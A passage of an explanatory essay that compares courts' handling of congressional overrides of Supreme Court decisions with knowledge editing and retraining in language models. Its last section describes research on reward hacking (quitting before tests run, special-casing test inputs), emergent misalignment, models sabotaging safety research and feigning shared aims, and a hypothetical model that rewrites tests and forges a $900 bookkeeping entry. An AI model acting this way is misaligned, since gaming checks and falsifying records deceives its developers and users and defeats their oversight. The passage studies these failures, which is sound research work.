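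Existing benchmarks are unlikely to reveal the problem. *NitiBench+* (2026) reviewed 53 sets of legal test questions from 19 jurisdictions and found that none graded a model on whether it used the right version of a statute. It also found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cited law that had changed since the court ruled, so questions drawn from old decisions can easily have outdated answers.

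A test for shadow precedents would have to do more than check the version. It could give a model the *Gilbert* opinion, the 1978 Act and the facts of a breastfeeding claim, and ask whether *Gilbert*'s definition of discrimination still applies. The grader would check whether the model found the Supreme Court's 1983 statement that Congress had rejected the reasoning as well as the result. If the Court has made no such statement about an override, a good answer would set out the competing readings, because lawyers disagree about which is correct.

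## A case where the old reasoning was dropped, and rules to make that normal

One override in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 removed both the result and the reasoning of *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989). When the Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2008, seven justices treated *Patterson* as though it were no longer part of the law. Widiss has proposed rules that would make this the normal starting point after an override.

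### *Patterson* and the law before it

In *Patterson*, a Black employee said her employer had harassed her and refused to promote her because of her race. She sued under section 1981, the 1866 law that gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. The Supreme Court held that the right to make a contract does not cover how an employer treats someone after hiring her, and that the right to enforce one protects only against interference with the legal process. The mechanics in *Rivers* lost because of this reading.

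The majority also wanted to protect Title VII's procedures, which send employees to the EEOC before they can sue. If section 1981 covered the same complaints, employees could skip that step. As Widiss recounts, the four dissenters thought the overlap was irrelevant and said the majority had weakened section 1981 for people with other kinds of contracts, whom Title VII does not protect.

Congress responded in 1991 by defining the disputed phrase. Making and enforcing contracts now "includes" performing, modifying and terminating them, and enjoying all their benefits and conditions. The definition does not mention retaliation.

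That omission became the issue in *CBOCS West, Inc. v. Humphries*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2008. Hedrick Humphries, a Black assistant manager at a Cracker Barrel restaurant, said that the company fired him because of his race and because he had complained that a colleague dismissed another Black employee for racial reasons. A trial judge dismissed his Title VII claims because he had not paid the filing fees on time. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only his retaliation claim under section 1981 remained.

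The company made an *expressio unius* argument, pointing out that Congress had expressly banned retaliation in Title VII, the age and disability discrimination laws and others, but did not mention it when it rewrote section 1981. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, found it "far more plausible" that Congress had meant to "embrace pre-*Patterson* law", under which employees could already sue for retaliation.

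The older law came from *Sullivan v. Little Hunting Park* (1969). Paul Sullivan, a white homeowner, rented his house to a Black tenant and assigned him a share that gave access to a private park. The association that ran the park refused to approve the assignment and expelled Sullivan when he protested. The Supreme Court let him sue under section 1982, a companion law from 1866 about property. Courts have long read sections 1981 and 1982 alike, so several appeals courts then allowed retaliation claims under section 1981. Almost all of them stopped after *Patterson* and started again after the override.

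Breyer read the 1991 amendment as removing *Patterson*, which had blocked retaliation claims, and then applied the case law that *Patterson* had interrupted. He therefore did not need to find retaliation in the words Congress added. This is the clean-slate reading of an override. Under it, the judge in the bicycle example would again ask whether the scooter endangered anyone.

The approach is hard to reconcile with *Ledbetter*, which the Court had decided a year earlier. The *Ledbetter* majority relied on the word "expanding" in the 1991 Act's purposes clause, and Widiss points out that the same clause introduces the override of *Patterson*. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Kennedy and Alito were in both majorities, and Alito wrote *Ledbetter*.

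The 2008 decision is also in some tension with *Rivers*, in which the Court held that *Patterson* stated what section 1981 had always meant. If so, the earlier appeals courts had been wrong to allow broader claims, yet in 2008 the justices relied on the law as those courts had understood it. The two decisions can be reconciled because *Rivers* was about events before the override, and Congress is free to adopt for the future a reading that the Court has called mistaken.

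*CBOCS* was an easier case than most disputes over shadow precedents. The new definition covers the termination of contracts, so it plainly reached Humphries's firing, and *Patterson* had never discussed retaliation. A House report said the amendment would "restore rights to sue for such retaliatory conduct", and every appeals court to rule on the question since 1991 had agreed. The majority could also point to a settled body of law to restore, which courts do not always have. They have struggled with the override of *Wards Cove*, for example, because Congress clearly rejected that decision but left uncertain what it thought of the earlier cases.

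In *Underwrites, Overrides, and Recovered Precedents*, Nourse (2018) uses the term "recovered precedent" for an older decision that an override revives. Her main example comes from the same amendment. In *Runyon v. McCrary* (1976), the Court had allowed Black families to use section 1981 against private schools that refused to admit their children. In 1991 Congress wrote into section 1981 that it protects people against "nongovernmental discrimination", which endorsed *Runyon* as well as overriding *Patterson*. But section 1981 separately guarantees the "equal benefit of all laws", and appeals courts have disagreed about whether private parties can violate that guarantee. So a court that returns to older law may still have to decide what that law covered.

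### Thomas and Easterbrook

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Scalia, dissented in *CBOCS*. He argued that section 1981 bans only racial discrimination, and that an employer who retaliates acts on a person's conduct, not race. He imagined an employer who fires anyone, Black or white, who complains of race discrimination. That employer retaliates, but gives Black and white employees the same contract rights.

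Thomas also denied that there was settled law to return to. In his view, *Sullivan* had held only that a white landlord could sue over the violation of his Black tenant's rights. The decision did not use the word "retaliation", and the Supreme Court had never ruled on retaliation under section 1981. He thought the majority was using respect for precedent to decide a new question. Even if *Sullivan* did recognize retaliation claims, he considered it wrong and warned against extending it to a second statute, so that "an error in one area metastasizes into others".

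Thomas cited *Patterson* only in passing, and a judge who had never heard of it could make the same argument from the text, so Thomas was not relying on a shadow precedent. His dissent shows that an employee can still lose when a judge sets an overridden decision aside.

Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook's dissent in the court below relied on *Patterson*. Judge Williams (2007), in *Humphries v. CBOCS West, Inc*, wrote for the appeals panel that sent the retaliation claim to trial. As Widiss quotes him, Easterbrook objected that "legislation does not 'overrule' decisions of the Supreme Court". He reasoned that Congress had changed the result in *Patterson*, but that the Court's instruction to interpret section 1981 so as to limit its overlap with Title VII still bound him, and that a retaliation claim under section 1981 would increase that overlap.

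Humphries illustrated the problem that worried Easterbrook, since he had lost his Title VII claims on a procedural point and was using section 1981 instead. Easterbrook was also right that only a court can overrule a precedent, but that does not establish that this part of *Patterson* survived. Once Congress extended section 1981 to firing and working conditions, an employee could bring nearly any complaint of race discrimination at work under both laws. The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that Congress had created that overlap deliberately. A judge who kept trying to minimize the overlap would be resisting the amendment.

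Easterbrook had a better argument that did not rely on *Patterson*, and Thomas quoted it. In 1964 the Supreme Court had allowed private lawsuits under one section of a securities law that did not mention them. The Court later abandoned that loose way of reading statutes. It never overruled the 1964 decision but refused to extend it to neighboring sections. Easterbrook asked why judges should treat *Sullivan* differently. That was a fair question, and the majority answered it mainly by pointing to how long courts had read the two 1866 provisions together.

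### Widiss's three rules

Widiss proposed two rules in 2009 and added a third in 2012:

1. When Congress overrides a court's interpretation of a statute, courts should presume that Congress rejected the reasoning as well as the result. They should read the original words afresh, together with the new text. A party can rebut the presumption.
2. The overridden interpretation no longer binds lower courts.
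3. Courts should presume that similar wording in other statutes follows the override, as long as that is, in the words of *Communication Breakdown*, "a reasonable interpretation of the pre-existing statutory language".

The first rule would do little for trial judges without the second, because they cannot reinterpret a statute while a higher court's reading still binds them. Widiss considered a milder version, in which lower courts would criticize the old decision but follow it until the Supreme Court ruled. She rejected it because some disputes never reach the Supreme Court and others take years to get there. She also rejected a rule that an override always wipes out the old reasoning, because a narrow amendment won by an interest group could then change much more law than Congress intended.

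The rules apply only to the parts of a decision closely related to the override, so *Price Waterhouse* would still bind lower courts on stereotypes. They do not apply to interpretations of the Constitution, so they would not have stopped the *Callais* majority from citing *Bolden* on the Fifteenth Amendment. Courts would also still apply other rules of interpretation, such as reading ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor.

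The bicycle example shows what could rebut the first presumption. Under Widiss's rule, the judge in the scooter case would ask what "vehicle" means without relying on the high court's wheels-and-rider test. But if the council had written "A vehicle is anything on wheels that carries a person, provided, however, that a bicycle is not a vehicle," it would have adopted the test with one exception, and the man on the scooter would have to pay.

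Less explicit evidence can also count. A narrow override looks more like an exception if the overridden decision had followed a long-standing interpretation. If the decision had instead broken with what most courts thought, Congress probably wanted to restore the earlier view. Widiss would also give the old reasoning more weight under broadly worded laws such as the Sherman Antitrust Act, where judges develop the rules case by case.

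*Ledbetter* is a harder test because it arose under the same statute as *Lorance* but also involved other precedents. Under the first rule, the justices would have presumed that Congress had rejected *Lorance*'s reasoning when it amended Title VII for seniority systems. But Congress had not overridden *Evans* and *Ricks*, which favored Goodyear, or *Bazemore*, which favored Ledbetter. Her claim resembled all three because it concerned old decisions, as in *Evans* and *Ricks*, and pay, as in *Bazemore*.

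Under Widiss's rule, Goodyear could have tried to rebut the presumption by pointing to the general rule about deadlines that Congress left out of the 1991 Act. If that failed, the majority could still have relied on *Evans* and *Ricks*, but not on *Lorance*'s distinction between open and disguised discrimination.

The third rule would have changed more in mixed-motive cases under the age discrimination law. A judge hearing such a case in 1998 would have found the motivating-factor test in Title VII but not in the age law. Under the 2009 rules, she would have been free to set aside the *Price Waterhouse* standard and adopt that test. Under the 2012 rule, she would have had to presume that the test applied if "because of" age could reasonably be read that way. Four justices had read the same phrase that way in 1989, so it would have been hard for her to call the reading unreasonable. The rule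 would also have weighed against the but-for test that the Supreme Court chose in *Gross*.

An employer could rebut the presumption if Congress had written the old standard into the age law when it amended Title VII. The other statute's wording could also rebut it, as the 1866 law's comparison with white citizens probably would.

The age example also shows a problem with the third rule. In Title VII, Congress paired the easier test with a limit on remedies. A judge can reasonably read "because of" to mean "partly because of", but she cannot easily read the limit into those words. If she borrows only the test, older workers could recover more than Title VII plaintiffs, but borrowing the limit too would mean applying text that Congress never put in the age law.

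### The cost of clearer drafting

Congress could try to solve the problem itself, and courts might encourage it by announcing that they will always read overrides narrowly. That rule would be predictable and would force Congress to vote on exactly how much of a decision it wanted to reject. Widiss agrees that Congress should draft with shadow precedents in mind. She suggests that it answer the Court's main rationale and not just the facts of one case, state its disagreement in a purposes clause, and write overrides as definitions whose examples are clearly illustrative.

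Illustrative definitions have had mixed results. Congress used one to override *Patterson*, and the Supreme Court discarded that decision's reasoning. Congress also used one to override *Gilbert*, but some judges still applied *Gilbert* to breastfeeding.

A purposes clause can state that Congress rejects a decision, but readers can easily miss it because the editors of the U.S. Code often leave such clauses out of the main text. Its wording can also work against the override, as the word "expanding" did in *Ledbetter*. Widiss (2014) therefore suggested in *Identifying Congressional Overrides Should Not Be This Hard* that Congress name the affected precedents in the statutory language. After Congress named *Sutton* and *Toyota* in 2008, citations to those decisions fell steeply, though some judges kept making mistakes.

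Naming the decision that a bill overrides can hurt the bill politically. Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo note in *The Conscious Congress* that a sponsor may avoid presenting an amendment as a response to the Supreme Court so as not to draw attention to it. They and their critics agree that overrides have declined sharply. A drafting requirement that makes each override more controversial would probably reduce the number of overrides further.

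Amending every related statute would take more work than any other remedy. Courts use Title VII as a model for housing and education law as well as employment law, and nobody has a complete list of the statutes a judge might consider related. If Congress amended the age and disability laws but forgot the housing law, a court could treat the omission as deliberate with more confidence than if Congress had amended only Title VII. The same thing can happen within a single statute. When a court gives three reasons for a decision and Congress rejects two, a judge may conclude that Congress approved of the third.

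Better drafting also cannot answer Widiss's deeper objection, that an override may correct a court's misreading of a statute whose words were already adequate. If judges give effect only to what an override adds, Congress can only keep adding examples.

Borgert (2021), in *Negative Legislation*, proposes that Congress enact a sentence stating that a named court's interpretation of a named provision is incorrect, and leave the courts to find a better one. He expects this to be easier to pass than an ordinary override, because legislators who agree that a court was wrong often disagree about the right interpretation.

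He illustrates the point with a law on reducing prison sentences. Suppose a court decides that judges may consider a prisoner's rehabilitation but not later changes in the law, and 40% of Congress agrees. The other 60% disagrees, but some want judges to consider both factors and the rest want them to consider neither. This majority can agree to reject the court's answer but not on new wording. The next court must choose among the remaining readings. One of these, under which judges would consider changes in the law but not rehabilitation, has no support in Congress.

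That risk may be why legislators have not tried the idea. Borgert checked the overrides of Supreme Court decisions in a survey covering 1967 to 2011 and found no example. Such a sentence would make the exception reading very hard to defend, since Congress would have condemned the interpretation and not just one of its results. But Borgert acknowledges that a judge could still argue about which parts of an opinion count as the "interpretation". The sentence also would not apply to related statutes unless it named them.

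### Objections to the rules

A textualist may object that only enacted words are law, and that Widiss would let judges enforce disapproval that Congress never enacted. Rehnquist made this objection in *Newport News*. Widiss's first two rules hold up fairly well against it. Congress didn't enact the overridden interpretation either, and a judge can reread the original statute, which Congress did enact, without consulting a committee report. The third rule is more vulnerable because it presumes that a meaning Congress adopted for one statute also belongs in another. Widiss's limit to reasonable readings helps, but a textualist would want the best reading of the age law, not just an acceptable one that matches Title VII.

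The bargaining objection is harder to answer. Nourse imagines committees in both chambers whose reports endorse a court decision on one part of bankruptcy law. To get the 60 votes they need in the Senate, the sponsors remove everything about that part from the bill. A judge who later followed the reports would give the sponsors something they had traded away. Widiss's presumption could produce similar results if judges treated it as permission to carry out the sponsors' wishes.

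Under Widiss's proposal, however, a judge who rejects the old reasoning still has to interpret the text rather than simply adopt the sponsors' alternative. Widiss accepts that narrow wording will invite a narrow interpretation. Evidence that legislators actually made a compromise should also help to rebut the presumption. She also accepts the remaining risk to compromises that left no trace in the text or the record.

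Critics could also doubt that a rebuttable presumption would change anything, since a judge who liked the old result could read the statute "afresh" and reach it again. Widiss expects this to happen sometimes, but the judge would have to defend the interpretation on its merits and could not claim that a higher court had required it. The presumption would also create some uncertainty while courts work out new readings, and Widiss thinks this may matter more in commercial law than in employment law. All her examples came from employment discrimination, and she called her case for a general rule preliminary.

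Finally, Congress may lack the power to tell courts how to interpret statutes. It cannot order a court to decide a particular case for one side under existing law, but it can change the law, even in ways that decide pending cases. In *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld an environmental statute that named two pending lawsuits, because Congress had in effect changed the requirements at issue in them. Borgert compares the rejection of an interpretation to an ordinary definition. If a court holds that a law about birds covers penguins, Congress may amend the law to exclude them, and nobody thinks it has taken over the judges' role.

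That argument works well for a law that rejects one reading of one statute. A general law telling courts how to treat all overrides would be more doubtful, and scholars disagree about whether Congress may impose such rules on future cases. The Supreme Court could avoid the question by adopting Widiss's presumptions itself. In *CBOCS*, the justices came close to applying the first presumption but did not announce a general rule. In 2020 Widiss was still asking Congress or the Court to provide one.

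### Laws that tell courts which decisions to follow

New York City has gone further than Congress in directing how courts read its civil rights law. Judges had long interpreted the city's law like its federal and state counterparts. In the Local Civil Rights Restoration Act of 2005, the city council told them to stop. Courts must now read the city law broadly, however they have read similar wording in federal or state law, and may treat those laws only as a minimum. The council wanted the opposite of Widiss's third rule, but it had the same complaint that judges were carrying over interpretations the legislature did not share.

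A state appeals court followed the instruction in *Williams v. New York City Housing Authority* (2009). Under federal law, harassment must be "severe or pervasive" before an employee can win. The court dropped that requirement for the city law and asked instead whether the employer had treated a woman less well because of her sex. Employers could still avoid liability for petty slights and trivial inconveniences.

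Other judges were slower to change. In *Mihalik v. Credit Agricole Cheuvreux* (2013), eight years after the Act, the Second Circuit was still reminding trial courts that they must analyze city claims separately from federal ones. In 2016 the council amended the law again and listed three decisions that had understood it correctly, including the majority opinion in *Williams*. This gave judges examples to follow if they were unsure what a broad reading required.

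The list left open questions that those three decisions had not addressed. In *Chauca v. Abraham* (2017), a woman had won a pregnancy discrimination case, but the trial judge had refused to let the jury consider punitive damages because she had not met the federal standard. The Second Circuit, which had adopted that standard for city claims in 2001, before the Restoration Act, asked New York's highest court whether it still applied. The state court held that it did not, but its judges disagreed about how far to take the instruction to read the law broadly when choosing a replacement. The majority borrowed a test from the state's general law on punitive damages, while a dissenting judge wanted one that was easier to meet.

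California's legislature named decisions it disliked as well as ones it approved. Section 12923 of the state's Government Code, a workplace harassment provision in force since 2019, rejects *Brooks v. City of San Mateo* (2000). In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a coworker's single sexual assault on an emergency dispatcher was not severe enough to create a hostile workplace. Courts may not use that opinion to decide what counts as harassment under the state's employment law. The section also disapproves of "any language, reasoning, or holding" in a state appeals court decision that suggested the standard could vary with the type of workplace. That wording makes it hard for a judge to say that the legislature objected only to the result.

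California courts have generally followed the section. In *Beltran v. Hard Rock Hotel Licensing* (2023), an appeals court revived a server's harassment claim and cautioned against relying on stricter decisions from before 2019, the kind of derivative precedent that misled judges after the disability amendments. In *Bailey v. San Francisco District Attorney's Office* (2024), the state supreme court held that a coworker's single use of a racial slur can be severe enough to support a claim. These rulings are encouraging, but they do not show what effect naming specific decisions had, because the legislature also directly stated the new rule that one incident can be enough.

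California could not override *Brooks* as an interpretation of Title VII, so an employee there who sues over a single incident under both state and federal law may still see the decision cited against her federal claim.

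## Language models with an edited fact: which conclusions change and which do not

A model may give outdated law because the amendment was missing from its training data. Researchers can rule out that explanation with a simpler experiment, in which they change one fact inside a language model, check that it gives the new answer, and then ask questions whose answers depend on that fact. If the model still gives the old answers to those questions, it resembles a court that applies an override only to the specific point it addresses and otherwise keeps following the overridden decision.

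### How researchers change one fact

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, which combine them with other numbers called *weights*. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts billions of weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Given "The capital of France is", a trained model will predict "Paris", but no single weight holds that fact, so an engineer cannot look up an entry and change it.

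Engineers can change what a model says by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. *Knowledge editing* aims only to change one fact and leave everything else alone. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, sort the methods into four groups. Methods in the first group find the weights most closely associated with a fact and alter them. Those in the second train another model to work out the changes, and those in the third add extra weights beside the original ones. Those in the fourth leave the weights alone, store the new fact elsewhere and supply it when it is relevant to a question.

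The best-known methods in the first group are ROME and MEMIT. As *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) explains, ROME identifies the layers that store factual knowledge and updates their weights, and MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. Both treat a layer as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers k, called the key, represents the subject of the question. The layer multiplies k by a grid of weights W to get a value, v = Wk, which later layers turn into an answer. The editing method computes the value v′ that leads to the new answer, then adds a change Δ to the weights so that (W + Δ)k = v′. A newer method, AlphaEdit, also requires that Δ leave the values for a set of other keys unchanged, to protect facts that should stay the same. Neither requirement covers the conclusions that follow from the new fact.

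### A new prime minister

Suppose a model's training data ended in early October 2022, when Liz Truss was prime minister of the United Kingdom. An engineer edits the model so that it names her successor, Rishi Sunak, as prime minister. The model has already learned who Sunak's wife is and where he was born, because he was a well-known politician before he took office.

| Question | Answer before the edit | Correct answer after it |
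|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister? | Liz Truss | Rishi Sunak |
| Who is the prime minister's spouse? | Hugh O'Leary | Akshata Murty |
| Where was the prime minister born? | Oxford | Southampton |
| Who was the prime minister's predecessor? | Boris Johnson | Liz Truss |
| Where was Liz Truss born? | Oxford | Oxford |

The engineer changed only the first answer. To get the spouse and birthplace right, the model has to identify the new prime minister and then retrieve a fact about him. The question about the predecessor is harder, because the correct answer is the name that the edit removed. A method that simply replaces "Truss" with "Sunak" may destroy the information needed to answer it. The last question tests whether the edit has damaged a fact that should stay the same.

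*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) uses the same office to illustrate the problem. A model that has learned of Sunak's appointment may correctly name him as prime minister but still fail to name the prime minister's wife.

### The ripple-effect test of 2023

Early tests of editing methods mostly checked whether the new answer survived rewording and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) added questions about an edit's consequences, which they called "ripple effects". Their test, RippleEdits, has six kinds of question, which they illustrate with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

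| Kind of question | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
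| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The questions about the prime minister's spouse and birthplace belong to the second kind.

The test contains 4,000 edits according to the paper's breakdown, but 5,000 according to its abstract. Half are real facts that had recently been added to the database Wikidata. The other half are false, such as London being the capital of France, and concern either random or popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average. Cohen and colleagues scored an edit only if the model gave the new fact when asked directly, and scored a follow-on question only if the model had already known the other facts it required. A low score therefore means that the model failed to apply the new fact, not that it lacked the other facts.

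They tried ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to compute the changes. The average scores on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, were:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

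Models scored much higher, at least 86.8% in every setting, when the question used another name for the same person. The editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across all six kinds of question, depending on the model and the set of edits.

Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the edits about random subjects, this method averaged 82.5% with the LLaMA model, compared with 48.7% for ROME.

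The researchers examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. The model had kept its original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or made a new error. Most of these failures are therefore poor analogies for shadow precedents, in which courts keep applying the old reasoning.

### Newer methods and the missing step

Later methods reliably change the direct answer but still often get its consequences wrong. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests ten methods, including its own, on the popular subjects in RippleEdits. On LLaMA3, a model with 8 billion weights, the methods got the direct question right 94.5% to 99.2% of the time but the logical consequences only 53.8% to 72.1%. The researchers made the task easier by giving every method a set of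 related facts to edit along with the main one. This is like Congress amending the related statutes itself instead of leaving courts to draw the inference.

Extending an edit to more related facts can also damage facts that should stay the same. In a separate analysis of five methods on an older model, Huang and colleagues found that the methods updated an average of 63% of the facts that should have changed and corrupted 65% of those that should not have.

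*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation of why a model can learn an edited fact without updating the conclusions that follow from it. In Shi's illustration, engineers fine-tune a model on the statement that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. The model answers "Japan" when asked for her country, but names the leader of her old country when asked for her country's head of state.

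To answer the second question without writing out any steps, the model has to represent "her country" as a list of numbers in its middle layers, then use those numbers to find the head of state. Shi measured whether these numbers were closer to those the model produces when it reads the name of the new country (or other entity) or the name of the old one. At the layer where the model finishes using them, they were closer to the new one in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after fine-tuning. The training changed the model's final output but mostly left the intermediate step based on the old fact.

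Shi then replaced those numbers with the ones for the new entity and changed nothing else. On the model Qwen2.5, accuracy on one form of the questions rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. This is good evidence that the model could still perform the second step but was starting from the wrong numbers. A training method that corrects the intermediate numbers directly reached 71% on the full test, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning.

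The unedited model scored only 54% on the same chains of facts using what it had originally learned. Some failures after an edit therefore reflect a general weakness at combining two facts in one step rather than the influence of the old fact. In 25% to 56% of their errors, the fine-tuned models repeated the new fact, for example by giving "Japan" as the head of state.

### Reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer could in principle avoid this problem by stating the new fact and working from it, but reasoning can also undo the edit. Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on 38 realistic updates, mostly new officeholders and company heads with invented names. After they edited it with AlphaEdit, the model answered 96.5% of the direct questions correctly when it replied immediately, but only 17.5% when it reasoned first. On questions that referred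 to the office indirectly, it scored about 4% either way.

One edit replaced Estonia's head of state with an invented man, Marek Lepp. The researchers then asked the edited model who led the country of Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former Estonian president. The model identified Ilves as Estonian, used what it had learned about the country's presidents, and answered with the real one, Alar Karis.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose reasoning often led it back to outdated knowledge. They also compared several editing methods with SCR, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt.

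| Method | Direct question, one edit | Follow-on questions, one edit | Follow-on questions, after a series of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36% | 18% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 9% | 8% |
| SCR (fact in the prompt) | 85% | 42% | 45% |

ROME's score fell to zero because repeated changes to the weights had ruined the model's answers generally, including those to the direct questions.

Different training can largely prevent models from returning to old facts. Gao and colleagues presented each new fact in an invented news story and had the model write questions that required combining the fact with others. They then trained the model to answer those questions without the story. After this training, it scored 94% on the indirect questions with reasoning on. It scored 99% on 32 harder questions that each required two or three of the new facts.

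In one version of the training, the model also learned from written reasoning. It later answered every direct question correctly when trained with stories, but only 10.5% when the researchers replaced the stories with bare statements. The reasoning used with the bare statements included remarks that the model had to accept the user's fact even though it conflicted with real-world knowledge. Gao and colleagues think the model learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption for a particular question. That is a little like the exception reading of an override, which confines the new rule to the case that prompted it.

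Implausible edits were harder to get the model to use consistently. After training on final answers alone, the model scored 89% on follow-on questions about edits such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish", but only 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case it recalled an edited marriage, labeled it "fictional" and reverted to what it had learned before the edit. Training on written reasoning as well raised that score to 83%. *CRANE* (2026) describes similar behavior in reasoning models that also read images, which reject an edited fact when it contradicts the image.

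### Putting the new fact in the prompt

In both Cohen's and Ren's tests, supplying the new fact with the question worked better than changing the model's weights. Models that answered questions about amended German statutes also did best when a search system gave them the provisions in force. But according to *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), the old answer may remain likely even with the new fact in the prompt. *SAKE* (2025) found that the method is also vulnerable to irrelevant text and to prompts that cast doubt on the new fact.

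The system also has to find the right fact for each question. A question about the prime minister's wife may not mention Sunak, and if the search misses the update, the model answers from its unchanged weights. Gao and colleagues compared their training with a prompting method that adds worked examples as well as new facts. Their trained model did better on most measures, and its prompts averaged 32 word pieces instead of 775. The prompting method's results improved when they gave it exactly the facts each question required, so part of its difficulty was finding them.

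### How far the comparison with courts holds

Shi's example is the closest match to what the courts did. The model gives Lena Hart's new country when asked directly but uses the old one to answer a second question that depends on her country. After 1991, courts applied the new rule to seniority systems but kept using *Lorance* for other claims. Anyone who checked only the amended point would have thought the correction had worked.

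Old conclusions persist in courts and in models for different reasons. A judge who applied *Gilbert* to breastfeeding was relying on a written rationale from a court he had to obey, and he could argue that Congress had left that rationale in place. A model still gives the old answer about the head of state because the training did not change the numbers that the second step uses. The old fact has no authority and comes with no rationale that the model is bound to follow.

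Reasoning models are somewhat more like judges because they sometimes write out reasons for disregarding an edit. The usual reason is that the edit conflicts with everything else the model has learned. This is often true, because researchers deliberately make many test edits false. A judge who disagrees with an override, however, cannot dismiss it as fictional.

The correct answer is also much clearer for an edited model than for a court. If Sunak is the prime minister, then the prime minister's wife is Akshata Murty, and any other name is a mistake. The council's sentence about bicycles did not settle the scooter case, and a judge who kept the old test might have been doing what the council wanted. Researchers can therefore calculate an error rate for an edited model, which Broughman and Widiss could not do for courts by counting citations.

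## Retrained models: when a corrected lesson persists in related situations

Correcting a model's conduct is harder than editing a fact, where engineers know exactly which answer they want to change. To correct conduct, they can usually only give the model examples of good behavior and hope it also behaves well in situations the examples leave out. In several experiments, retrained models behaved well in situations like the examples but kept misbehaving in others, much as some courts applied an override only to the facts it named. In other experiments, a small amount of training changed a model's conduct broadly.

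### How a model learns the wrong lesson

After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers may want working software, but they can reward only what they can measure, such as whether the code passes a set of tests. A model can get the same reward by passing the tests without writing working software, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

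In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) deliberately trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution could not pass. The model could still earn the reward by making the program quit before any test ran, or by making it detect the test inputs and return the expected outputs. The instructions hinted at these tricks. In the runs where the model learned them, it used them on nearly every problem by the end of training.

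The reward does not determine what general lesson the model learns. The model may learn to quit early on this kind of coding problem, to satisfy the checker by any means, or to cheat whenever cheating is rewarded. All three lessons lead to the same code during training, so developers can tell them apart only by testing the model on different tasks.

Some models learn a very broad lesson. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which several members of the same team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*. A model is *misaligned* when it acts against what its developers and users intend.

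Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that reward hacking can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), it trained models on coding tasks with loopholes. According to Jose and Stastny, the models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

### Good conduct in chat, misconduct in agent work

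Anthropic then tried to correct these models with standard safety training, which rewards a model according to human judgments of its answers, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that misaligned behavior fell to zero on chat-like tests. On *agentic* tests, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task, up to 70% of the misalignment remained, with the highest figure coming from the tests where the training helped least. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists concealment of intent among the behaviors that can survive later safety training.

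A hypothetical example shows how a developer could miss the problem. A company trains a model to fix software by rewarding it whenever the tests pass, and the model learns to rewrite the tests. The company retrains it on a thousand conversations in which a user asks whether to rewrite a failing test and the model advises fixing the program instead. The model then gives good advice every time. Later, the company has it do the bookkeeping, where a program checks that two totals match. When the totals differ by $900, the model adds a false entry to make them match.

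The thousand conversations may have taught the model to advise users against cheating, to leave software tests alone, or to do what people want rather than what the checker measures. Only the last lesson rules out the false entry. Similarly, the council's sentence about bicycles left unclear how much of the court's definition the council had rejected.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of correction under more controlled conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When instructed to answer in a Python template, which resembled the original coding examples, it gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time, roughly ten times the rate without the template. Even so, the retraining had removed nearly all of the misaligned behavior that these questions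 could detect.

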